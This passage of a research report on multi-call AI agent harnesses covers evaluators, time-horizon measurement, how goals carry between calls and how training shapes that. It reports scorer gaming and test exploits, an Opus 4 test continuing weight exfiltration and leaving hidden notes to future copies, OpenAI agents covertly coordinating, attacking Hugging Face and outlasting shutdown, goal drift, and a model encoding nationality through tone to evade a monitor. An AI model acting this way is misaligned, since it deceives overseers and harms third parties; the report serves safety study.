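Still, the results are evidence against relying on either a full history or a reset. Keeping more history in view wouldn't have helped an agent that ignored evidence already in its prompt. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it after a fresh start. In ten runs, the manager had given its team a garbled or different task, which a single agent can't do because it has no team.

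According to the same analysis, an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs, but nobody has tested this by rerunning them with such a judge.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic described a harness with an independent judge in March 2026. One of its engineers had noticed that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. Making a separate evaluator sceptical turned out to be much easier than making an agent critical of itself. The harness had three roles:

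- The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves most technical details open, so that an early error in them can't spread to everything built later.
- The *generator* writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The *evaluator* opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed list of faults.

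Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" would mean. The agreement for one sprint contained 27 tests.

The engineer gave a single agent and the full harness the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its central feature didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the player's input. The harness's planner turned the sentence into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, although one level had a wall that the engineer's character couldn't jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

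The comparison used one request and one run of each system, and the person who built the harness judged the results. A fairer baseline would have given the single agent the same budget to test and repair its own game. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the application anyway, so the engineer rewrote its prompt several times.

The harness divided the work by role more than by time. It ran as one continuous session with compaction, without the resets that Anthropic had used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic writes that with Opus 4.5 the resets "had become dead weight", because the newer model no longer wrapped up its work early. Neither article gives success rates with and without resets, so it is unknown how much the resets helped either model.

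The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Removing too much at once made it perform worse, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the stronger model was another reason to simplify. The engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator had finished building it. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious application without it. When asked for a music production program, this version ran for about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

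Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. As models improve, the evaluator becomes unnecessary for some tasks and useful for harder ones.

### How long can one agent work?

The most widely cited measure is the *50% time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

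In May 2026, METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lower estimates are uncertain too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction because of how METR estimates human completion times, though their doubling rate hardly changed.

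Cheating makes measurement even harder. METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs where the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

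Agents appear to do worse on work inside AI companies than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of four hours. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools, so it isn't a direct measurement. But a developer who plans to leave one agent alone for a day should probably give more weight to the company figures, because few real projects are as clearly specified as a benchmark task.

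### Do better models make division unnecessary?

Anthropic's experience suggests that the benefit of dividing a task shrinks, at least in part, as models improve, because two successive models each made a piece of its harness redundant. The 45% rule also suggests this, but Yang and Shi couldn't determine whether the benefit shrinks because their estimate was compatible with both a steep decline and an increase.

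The opposing view is that the benefits of dividing work and using a stronger model combine. In the recursive experiments described earlier, GPT-5 scored higher on the pairs task as the harness allowed deeper division, while the weaker Qwen3-Coder mostly did worse. Better models may be more skilled at dividing work and using other calls' answers.

A simple calculation shows how both views can be partly right. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, so that with a horizon of *H* hours it finishes a task of *L* hours with probability 0.5^(*L*/*H*). Splitting a 16-hour task into 16 one-hour pieces doesn't help by itself. With a 16-hour horizon, each piece succeeds 95.8% of the time, and all 16 succeed half the time, just as before. But now the harness can check each piece. If the check catches 90% of failures, passes all correct work, and the harness repeats whatever fails,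 the results are:

| Length of task | Model's horizon | One run without checks | One-hour pieces with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 50% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 71% | 97% |
| 160 hours | 32 hours | 3% | 70% |

Doubling the model's horizon reduces the benefit of division on the 16-hour task from 43 percentage points to 26. The stronger model still needs division to have a reasonable chance of completing the 160-hour task. If people give better models longer projects, division can remain useful even as models stop needing it for the shorter ones.

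The calculation assumes that the task can be divided cleanly and that good checks exist, which is often false outside software. The gain also comes from the checks, and a harness could stop a continuing agent every hour to test its work without erasing its history. A developer who wants reliability should therefore add checks first, and add resets only if the model does measurably better with them.

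For the library, one session could probably draft the first timetable with every document in view, avoiding most of the 85 calls in the tree. Several calls could look for shelf suppliers in parallel, since those searches hardly depend on one another. A separate call should compare the timetable with the council's promises. When the builder writes in month five, a new planning call makes sense because weeks have passed. It can read a short note and the builder's letter, and open the old files only if the two conflict.

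## How can a goal pass from one call to the next?

The harness copies the council's promise into every prompt, so every call in the library's chain takes the exams into account. The promise is an assigned goal, which a person chose and anyone can read in the prompts.

An aim that nobody assigned can also shape several calls. Suppose the call that compares shelf suppliers leaves out one firm's late deliveries. Two months later, the call that drafts the contract gives the same firm generous deadlines, and the call that reports to the council describes the firm as dependable. Each output could look like an ordinary mistake, but together they keep the firm in the project, an aim that no prompt mentions. A *cross-call goal* is any aim that shapes behaviour across several calls, so the term covers both the council's promise and this favouritism.

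None of these calls needs information about the others, and the term doesn't imply anything about what happens inside the model. A developer can look for the source of the favouritism by changing one thing and rerunning the calls. If the favouritism disappears when neutral notes replace the old ones, the notes were passing it from call to call; otherwise, it has another source.

In the symbols introduced earlier, the harness builds a prompt from the carried state *s*, and the model draws an output from its distribution *P*. An aim can reach a later call through four channels:

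- the *prompt*, here meaning the instructions that the harness adds to each call;
- *stored notes and summaries*, the part of *s* that earlier calls wrote and the harness knowingly passes on;
- the *outside world*, the part of *s* that includes anything else one call can change and another can observe;
- the *weights*, which determine *P* and are the same in every call to the same model.

### The prompt

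A prompt can carry any aim that someone can put into words, including one the developer didn't think of as an aim. For example, if the prompt for each monthly report includes the instruction to "summarise progress and reassure the council", it could lead all twelve calls in a year to play down a problem such as a damp floor.

Prompts also contain text from other people and other calls, and a model may treat some of it as instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated investment firm. The developer's standing instructions, in the system prompt, were to maximise profits. A user message straight after the system prompt contained an instruction to minimise carbon emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently followed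 the user message.

Users normally have the right to give instructions, so a model that follows them isn't obviously making a mistake. But if a harness pastes the builder's letter or another call's output into the user message, some models may give that text more weight than the council's decision. The harness should at least label such text as information and keep the assigned goal separate from it.

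Every call needs a prompt, so nobody can close this channel, but it is the easiest one to inspect. The fixed instructions for the whole library project might fill two pages, and a person can approve every change to them.

### Stored notes and summaries

A note can carry a request as well as a fact. If one call writes "NEXT: order the remaining shelves from the same supplier", its preference becomes a task for another call. A note can also influence later calls by what it leaves out, for instance if it records one supplier's price but not two lower offers.

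The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, gives an early example of an unwanted aim continuing through notes. Testers gave the model a fictional scenario in which it had copied its own weights to an outside server without permission. A progress file described its earlier efforts, and the testers told it to continue. The model read the file and followed it without questioning whether it should. It generally continued such attempts when they appeared to be under way, though it rarely started one.

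Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who here was a past instance of the model. Ordinary training had done little to discourage the behaviour, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the released model still largely behaved this way. The prompt also told the model to continue, so the test can't show whether the file alone would have led to the same behaviour.

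A model that rarely starts an unwanted project, but usually continues one recorded in its notes, can pursue that project over many calls. Suppose each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting such a project and recording it in the notes. Over 1,000 calls, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If later calls don't use the notes, the project almost always ends with the call that started it. If each later call has a 95% chance of continuing the project, it lasts for 20 calls on average. A developer who tests only calls with empty notes would measure the chance of starting a project but not the chance of continuing one.

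The system card also includes findings by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice, but advised against releasing that version.

Anthropic replied that most, but not all, of the results were explained by the early version's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and some of the scenarios were visibly artificial. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the released model, but judged from similar scenarios that this model behaved roughly like others already in use. Anthropic's wider assessment found no coherent hidden goals. The notes therefore show that a 2025 model could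 write for later copies of itself when a prompt encouraged scheming, but nobody reported a later copy finding such a note and acting on it.

The harness could close the channel completely only by passing on nothing that a call has written. It can narrow the channel by replacing free text with fields. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens could in principle encode about 17 bits in each one, so a 200-token note could hold about 3,300 bits. A field that accepts only a month from 1 to 12 holds fewer than four bits. But fields leave out the reasons and doubts that make a handover useful. For a project like the library's, it is probably better to keep some free text and have a person or a different model compare it with the original documents.

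### Long and inherited histories

A full transcript can convey an aim without stating it, because it contains many examples of the model acting on that aim. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* with the investment simulation that Menon and colleagues later reused.

In each simulated quarter, the agent buys and sells stocks for a fictional firm. The system prompt assigns it a goal, either high profits or low emissions, and each stock serves only one of these goals. The researchers tried to make agents drift in two ways. In some runs, the agent received news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no instruction to change its goal. In others, the agent first pursued profits for a set number of quarters as a means to its real goal of cutting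 emissions, and then had to notice when to switch.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent normally put 80% of its available money into the right stocks but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. A separate score measured whether the agent failed to sell stocks left over from the earlier phase.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if they had the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 if they had the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift. Agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission stocks even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In general, agents were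 worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the distance between the system prompt and the decision but removed the examples of profit-seeking, and drift fell sharply for nearly every model. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Agents drifted more when there were more of these replies, which suggests they were copying the pattern of their earlier turns. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive. But it fits the results on self-conditioning, where a history full of errors led to more errors.

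By 2026, newer models resisted the original pressure almost completely. When Menon and colleagues ran models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba for 30 quarters with the profit goal, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted more than slightly. The newer models did much worse when they took over from it. The researchers gave each one the full transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then had it manage the next ten quarters under continued pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the assigned goal consistently.

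The researchers also had GPT-4o mini pursue a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters, followed by ten in which it should have returned to pursuing profits. They then gave its history to the models being tested. After ten more quarters, only GPT-5.1 had consistently removed all of the drift. Most of the others correctly identified the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old environmental stocks. In the library example, a call could make the same mistake by planning all new work around a move in month eleven but leaving the movers' original booking in place.

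The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the model orders a hospital's emergency queue by whether patients have insurance, while messages and deaths put pressure on it to consider how ill the patients are. Most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted much after inheriting a history of such pressure. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments, but they also note that the runs differed in length and that models may prefer one of the two goals.

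In both studies the experimenters supplied the competing goal, so the results show how a goal can spread through a history but not how it originates. The new models also received complete transcripts, which a chain of bounded calls normally wouldn't pass on. The version with the repeated token was the closest to a short handover, and its low drift suggests that starting a new session with the original goal and the current state of the project would prevent much of the drift. That seems especially sensible after changing models. Unsold stocks or old bookings would remain, so the new session would also need a list of existing commitments to check against the goal.

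### The outside world

A call that can act outside the harness can leave something there for a later call. For example, it can email the shelf supplier to ask for a reminder in month seven. When the reminder arrives, the harness puts it into a prompt like any other incoming mail, and nothing marks it as a message from an earlier call.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used this channel on a large scale during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment with no authorised way to contact the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated anyway. They used a shared internal service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files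 in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. One of them noticed that other agents were using the same service and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. The test's instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, but the agents soon began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, and they then spent days trying to defeat a check on their methods that OpenAI wasn't running. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

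OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The motive came partly from the assignment, since every agent was supposed to pass a test and most had the goal of learning how the scorer worked. But the shared projects went beyond the assignment. Agents assigned work to one another, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others after their own runs had ended. One agent set up an automatic message to tell the others about the scorer after its own shutdown, and described this as altruistic in its reasoning.

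Agents also often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

The board let these projects outlast the agents that began them. About ten hours after the first request, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the first agent gave it a file of findings and unfinished work. The new agent became a major coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Messages stayed on the board when technical resets returned agents to an earlier state, and some agents seem to have kept backup notes there for that reason.

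OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the shared service while investigating a security problem. But agents had set up another by the afternoon of July 8, less than a day after the new test began. Another group of agents found the main board after July 13 and adopted a method for signing messages that the earlier agents had invented.

These agents' sessions often ran to many millions of tokens, and some lasted for days. The agents also had tools and many chances to explore, so they were not bounded calls. The incident shows that separation between sessions can fail in practice, but it doesn't show that a model given one small task, no tools and a single output would form a shared aim with other calls, or even look for them.

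METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. The classification of motives is among the less certain results. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents, but the investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

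METR's work did not cover what in training caused the behaviour, though one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's own analysis, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment by May. OpenAI considered it as much an alignment failure (the models' aims were wrong) as a security failure.

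Closing this channel requires finding every place that one call can write to and another can read, including services not designed for communication. Giving each call its own disposable copy of each service would prevent most such contact. The plan in OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes tighter network access, more confined execution, closer monitoring and changes to training.

A project like the library's needs some contact with the outside world, because somebody has to write to the builder and read the replies. The harness can still run the calls without tools. A call would return a draft letter, a person or a small program would decide whether to send it, and the harness would store the reply next to the letter. If the supplier then sent a reminder in month seven, a reader could trace it to the call that drafted the request.

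### The shared weights

Calls to the same model also share all the tendencies that training produced. If the model tends to favour suppliers who write confidently, it will do so in both month two and month nine, even if no note connects the two calls. That alone could explain the favouritism in the earlier example. Because the weights stay fixed, they can't store new information about the project, but the tendencies already in them can make separate calls look coordinated.

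Shared weights also make it easier for one call to predict another. Suppose two calls have to choose the same folder from a list of 100 without communicating. If each picks at random, they match 1% of the time. If the model picks one particular folder 60% of the time, both calls pick it in 36% of cases (0.6²). In general, when a model picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two independent calls with the same prompt match with probability Σ*pᵢ*². The calls can match this way without reasoning about each other. A capable model could also coordinate deliberately, by working out what it would do in the other call's place. It might then take a step that is useless by itself, such as leaving a file in an odd location, because it predicts that a later call will look there.

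The July incident provides some weak evidence of this. METR noticed that agents often understood messages immediately, even when the messages seemed too short to make sense alone. METR suggests that the agents may have shared an implicit context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Agents also seem to have invented some things independently. Two of them created personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second didn't get the idea from the first. But the agents faced similar problems with the same tools and had read the same paper about the test, so different people in that situation might have had the same ideas too. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the rest, so agents didn't need identical weights to take part.

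A model might also follow its own earlier work more readily than someone else's. Menon and colleagues considered this possibility because other researchers had found signs that models recognise and prefer their own writing. They let each model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. The experiment didn't include the same change of goal with a history written by another model, so it can't show whether the models that failed to switch did so because the earlier work was their own.

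A harness can't stop a model's weights from influencing a call, but it can use different models for different jobs. If one model compares the suppliers and another checks the comparison, a preference for confident letters goes unnoticed only if both models have it. Both may well have it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A more direct test is to give the first model the same two offers a few hundred times, swap the firms' names in half of the trials, and count how often it chooses each name.

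Shared weights also make narrow channels more useful to a model with its own goal. A field that holds only a month can't describe a plan, but an earlier call could use it to indicate which of twelve plans a later call should follow, if both calls would generate the same twelve plans in the same order.

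## Can training make a call work for the benefit of later calls?

Before a project starts, a model's weights could already contain a tendency to help later calls. Whether training creates this tendency depends largely on which results count towards a call's score.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour over which training assigns reward, and it can include many calls. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of simulated library moves, each with 24 calls. The developer could score each call separately, which makes 24 episodes, or score the whole move once at the end of the year, which makes one episode of 24 calls.

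When each run gets a single score at the end, training makes every output in a successful run more likely, including those from month one. The month-one call remembers nothing from earlier simulations, but if runs tend to end well when it leaves a clear note about the shelf supplier, the trained model will leave clear notes more often. Developers usually want this, but the same process would also reinforce a note that misleads the call reporting to the council, if the council's satisfaction raises the final score.

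### Two ways to give credit

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer wouldn't want. To prevent hacks that take several steps to set up, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose changing how much credit each step receives. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. If *rᵢ* is the reward for call *i*, training tries to maximise the expected value of

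- *rᵢ* + *γrᵢ₊₁* + *γ*²*rᵢ₊₂* + … up to the last call, in ordinary reinforcement learning;
- *rᵢ* + *aᵢ*, in MONA.

The discount *γ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The approval *aᵢ* is an overseer's estimate of how much the call's output will help the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens afterwards. The overseer could be a person, another model or a prediction market.

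MONA can use the same recorded runs as ordinary training. Before updating the weights, the software cuts each run into one-step episodes and adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward. A call still gets credit for helping later calls, but only to the extent that the overseer expected it to help.

### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods on programming problems. In one call, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a problem. In the next, it writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of these tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character. The tests' score is given a tenth of the weight of the code's score.

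For example, suppose the correct solution to a problem takes 300 characters. The model could write ten varied tests and solve the problem, or write one trivial test ten times and pass it with 40 characters of code. Leaving out small terms for formatting and the number of tests, the rewards would be:

| | Varied tests, correct code | One trivial test, useless code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
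| Reward for the code | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Credit to the test-writing call, ordinary training (*γ* = 1) | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Credit to the test-writing call, MONA | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training gives the test-writing call about twice as much credit for the trivial test. MONA gives equal credit, so it doesn't train the model to make the next call's job easier.

The results of ten training runs per method agreed with what this calculation suggests. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both models produced such repeated, trivial tests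 during training, so the difference wasn't due to the MONA model failing to discover the trick.

The researchers had to make the setting somewhat artificial by telling the model that it was a bad programmer. Otherwise, it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

### A hidden message in a summary

Another of their experiments is closer to a chain of bounded calls, because the later call sees only a note from the earlier one. The first call summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. The second call accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

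With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. The summary reported a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that her margin was extremely low when an otherwise identical application described her as English. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's score of about 0.4.

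To test whether the two calls had adapted to each other, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of the model without this training. Early on, the copy decided almost as well as the trained model, so their tone was influencing any reader. Later, the trained model decided better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned, without being asked, to decode signals in its own summaries.

The monitor may have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed it through tone instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

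MONA's protection failed when the approval depended on outcomes. In one version, the researchers let an untrained copy of the model decide on each loan and used the result as the approval for the summary. The summaries began to convey nationality again. Training no longer rewarded the model for coordinating with its own later call, but it still rewarded the model for influencing the copy.

### A blocked camera and an auction

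Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences with a game on a 4 × 4 grid. A player earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The intended solution is to push in one box, but a player can hack the game by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes.

The player blocked the camera more often when training counted rewards further ahead. With MONA and accurate approval, the player learned the intended solution. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera. MONA also retrained a player that had started out blocking the camera every time.

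*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the original team's released data. With ordinary training, a neural network player used the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended solution 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a real overseer could offer. The best such run had no hacks, but it reached the intended solution only 11.9% of the time. These pilots used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the player may have had too little training to learn either behaviour, and the results don't yet show that imperfect approval is safe.

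An auction experiment by Farquhar and colleagues was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes used the size of an opening bid to signal how much they could pay, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits. Even when a reward that spans several steps makes coordination profitable, training may not produce lasting coordination.

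### The costs and limits of MONA

A MONA model will almost always score lower on measured reward, because its training doesn't maximise the total. It also can't easily learn a good strategy that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in the board game Go. Top players thought it was a blunder during the game but admired it afterwards. In theory, a perfect overseer would remove this disadvantage. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as imitating that expert.

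In 2025 the researchers didn't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They intended it for much more capable systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

The method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. A call can also produce output that looks better to the overseer than it is. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

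Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, add that the method doesn't guarantee safety even against plans that span several steps. A harmful plan might look good to the overseer at every step. A model might also pick up a goal of its own in training, reason about its later copies, and take a step that commits them to that goal. MONA doesn't reward the model for doing this, but the model could still do it.

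Under MONA, the library's head librarian would judge each draft when the model writes it. She wouldn't have to wait a year to score it, but she also couldn't change the score after learning how the move went.

### Short-sighted training can still favour the future

Before MONA, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training on immediate reward alone doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. They studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. For instance, a news recommender meant to predict clicks can either improve its predictions or change its readers until they are easier to predict.

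Their simplest test with rewards is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount *γ* to 0, so training should have taught the agents to defect, and it did with a basic learning algorithm.

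Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. No learner's own updates counted future rewards, but learners that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when the program compared them, so the program copied them.

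Another algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, failed without any such selection. When an agent usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection −0.5, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection. In three of five runs, agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating the learners among copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests, though up to 20% of moves were still cooperative when there were ten learners and replacement happened after every round. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests drift faster.

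These agents were tiny, and the one in the game had a single adjustable number, but the same kind of selection could easily occur with language models. A developer might train every library call on its own reward, try ten versions of the model on whole simulated moves, and keep the version whose moves ended best. That choice favours calls that help later ones, even though the training didn't. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith analyses such cases and suggests that this outer selection may be much weaker than the direct effect of training.

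### Goals within the episode and beyond it

That analysis comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether models might behave well in training to gain power later. He distinguishes the unit a developer calls an episode from the *incentivized episode*, his term for the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't exceed six months, because events after July 1 can't affect the weights. It can be much shorter, but also longer than the developer assumes. For example, training a language model to predict the next word also rewards computation that helps it predict later words.

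A *beyond-episode goal* gives a model a reason to influence what happens after the episode ends, while a *within-episode goal* doesn't. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The model could learn the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes or the goal of getting coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

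Carlsmith thinks goals may extend beyond the episode because they don't come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem might learn to want the problem solved even after the five minutes are over. However, training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward now for something later. Developers can also test for the longer goal by offering the model a chance to give up some coins now for more after the episode, and penalising it if it accepts. But a model that understands it is in training might refuse the offer to prevent developers from changing its goal, and the test would then miss the models that matter most.

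Longer episodes don't directly reward goals without a time limit, since a model trained on month-long episodes gets no reward for what happens a year later. Still, Carlsmith suspects that training on longer episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it accustoms the model to reasoning about distant consequences.

He also considers short episodes with rewards based on predicted long-term results, similar to MONA's approval. Such rewards could give a model a long-term goal, but the predictions may be too rough to control which goal. Even if the librarian correctly judges that a draft will help the library move on time, her approval can't determine whether the model learns to care about the move, her opinion of its drafts, or keeping a particular supplier. MONA removes the training reward for setting up later calls to score well, but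 it doesn't control which goals a model learns from the approval.

### How developers train coordinated calls

Several recent research systems include an *orchestrator*, a model trained to divide a task and assign the pieces to other models or tools. Their published training methods all base the reward on the whole chain of calls.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025) gives each complete run a single score. A run that doesn't solve the task gets zero, and a successful run's score depends on computing cost, delay and the user's preferences among tools. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, not the models that carry out its instructions. The orchestrator's score depends on the performance and cost of the whole run, and on whether the orchestrator's plans are complete enough to execute. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes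 the more general case, in which one reward covers the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the step that combines their results.

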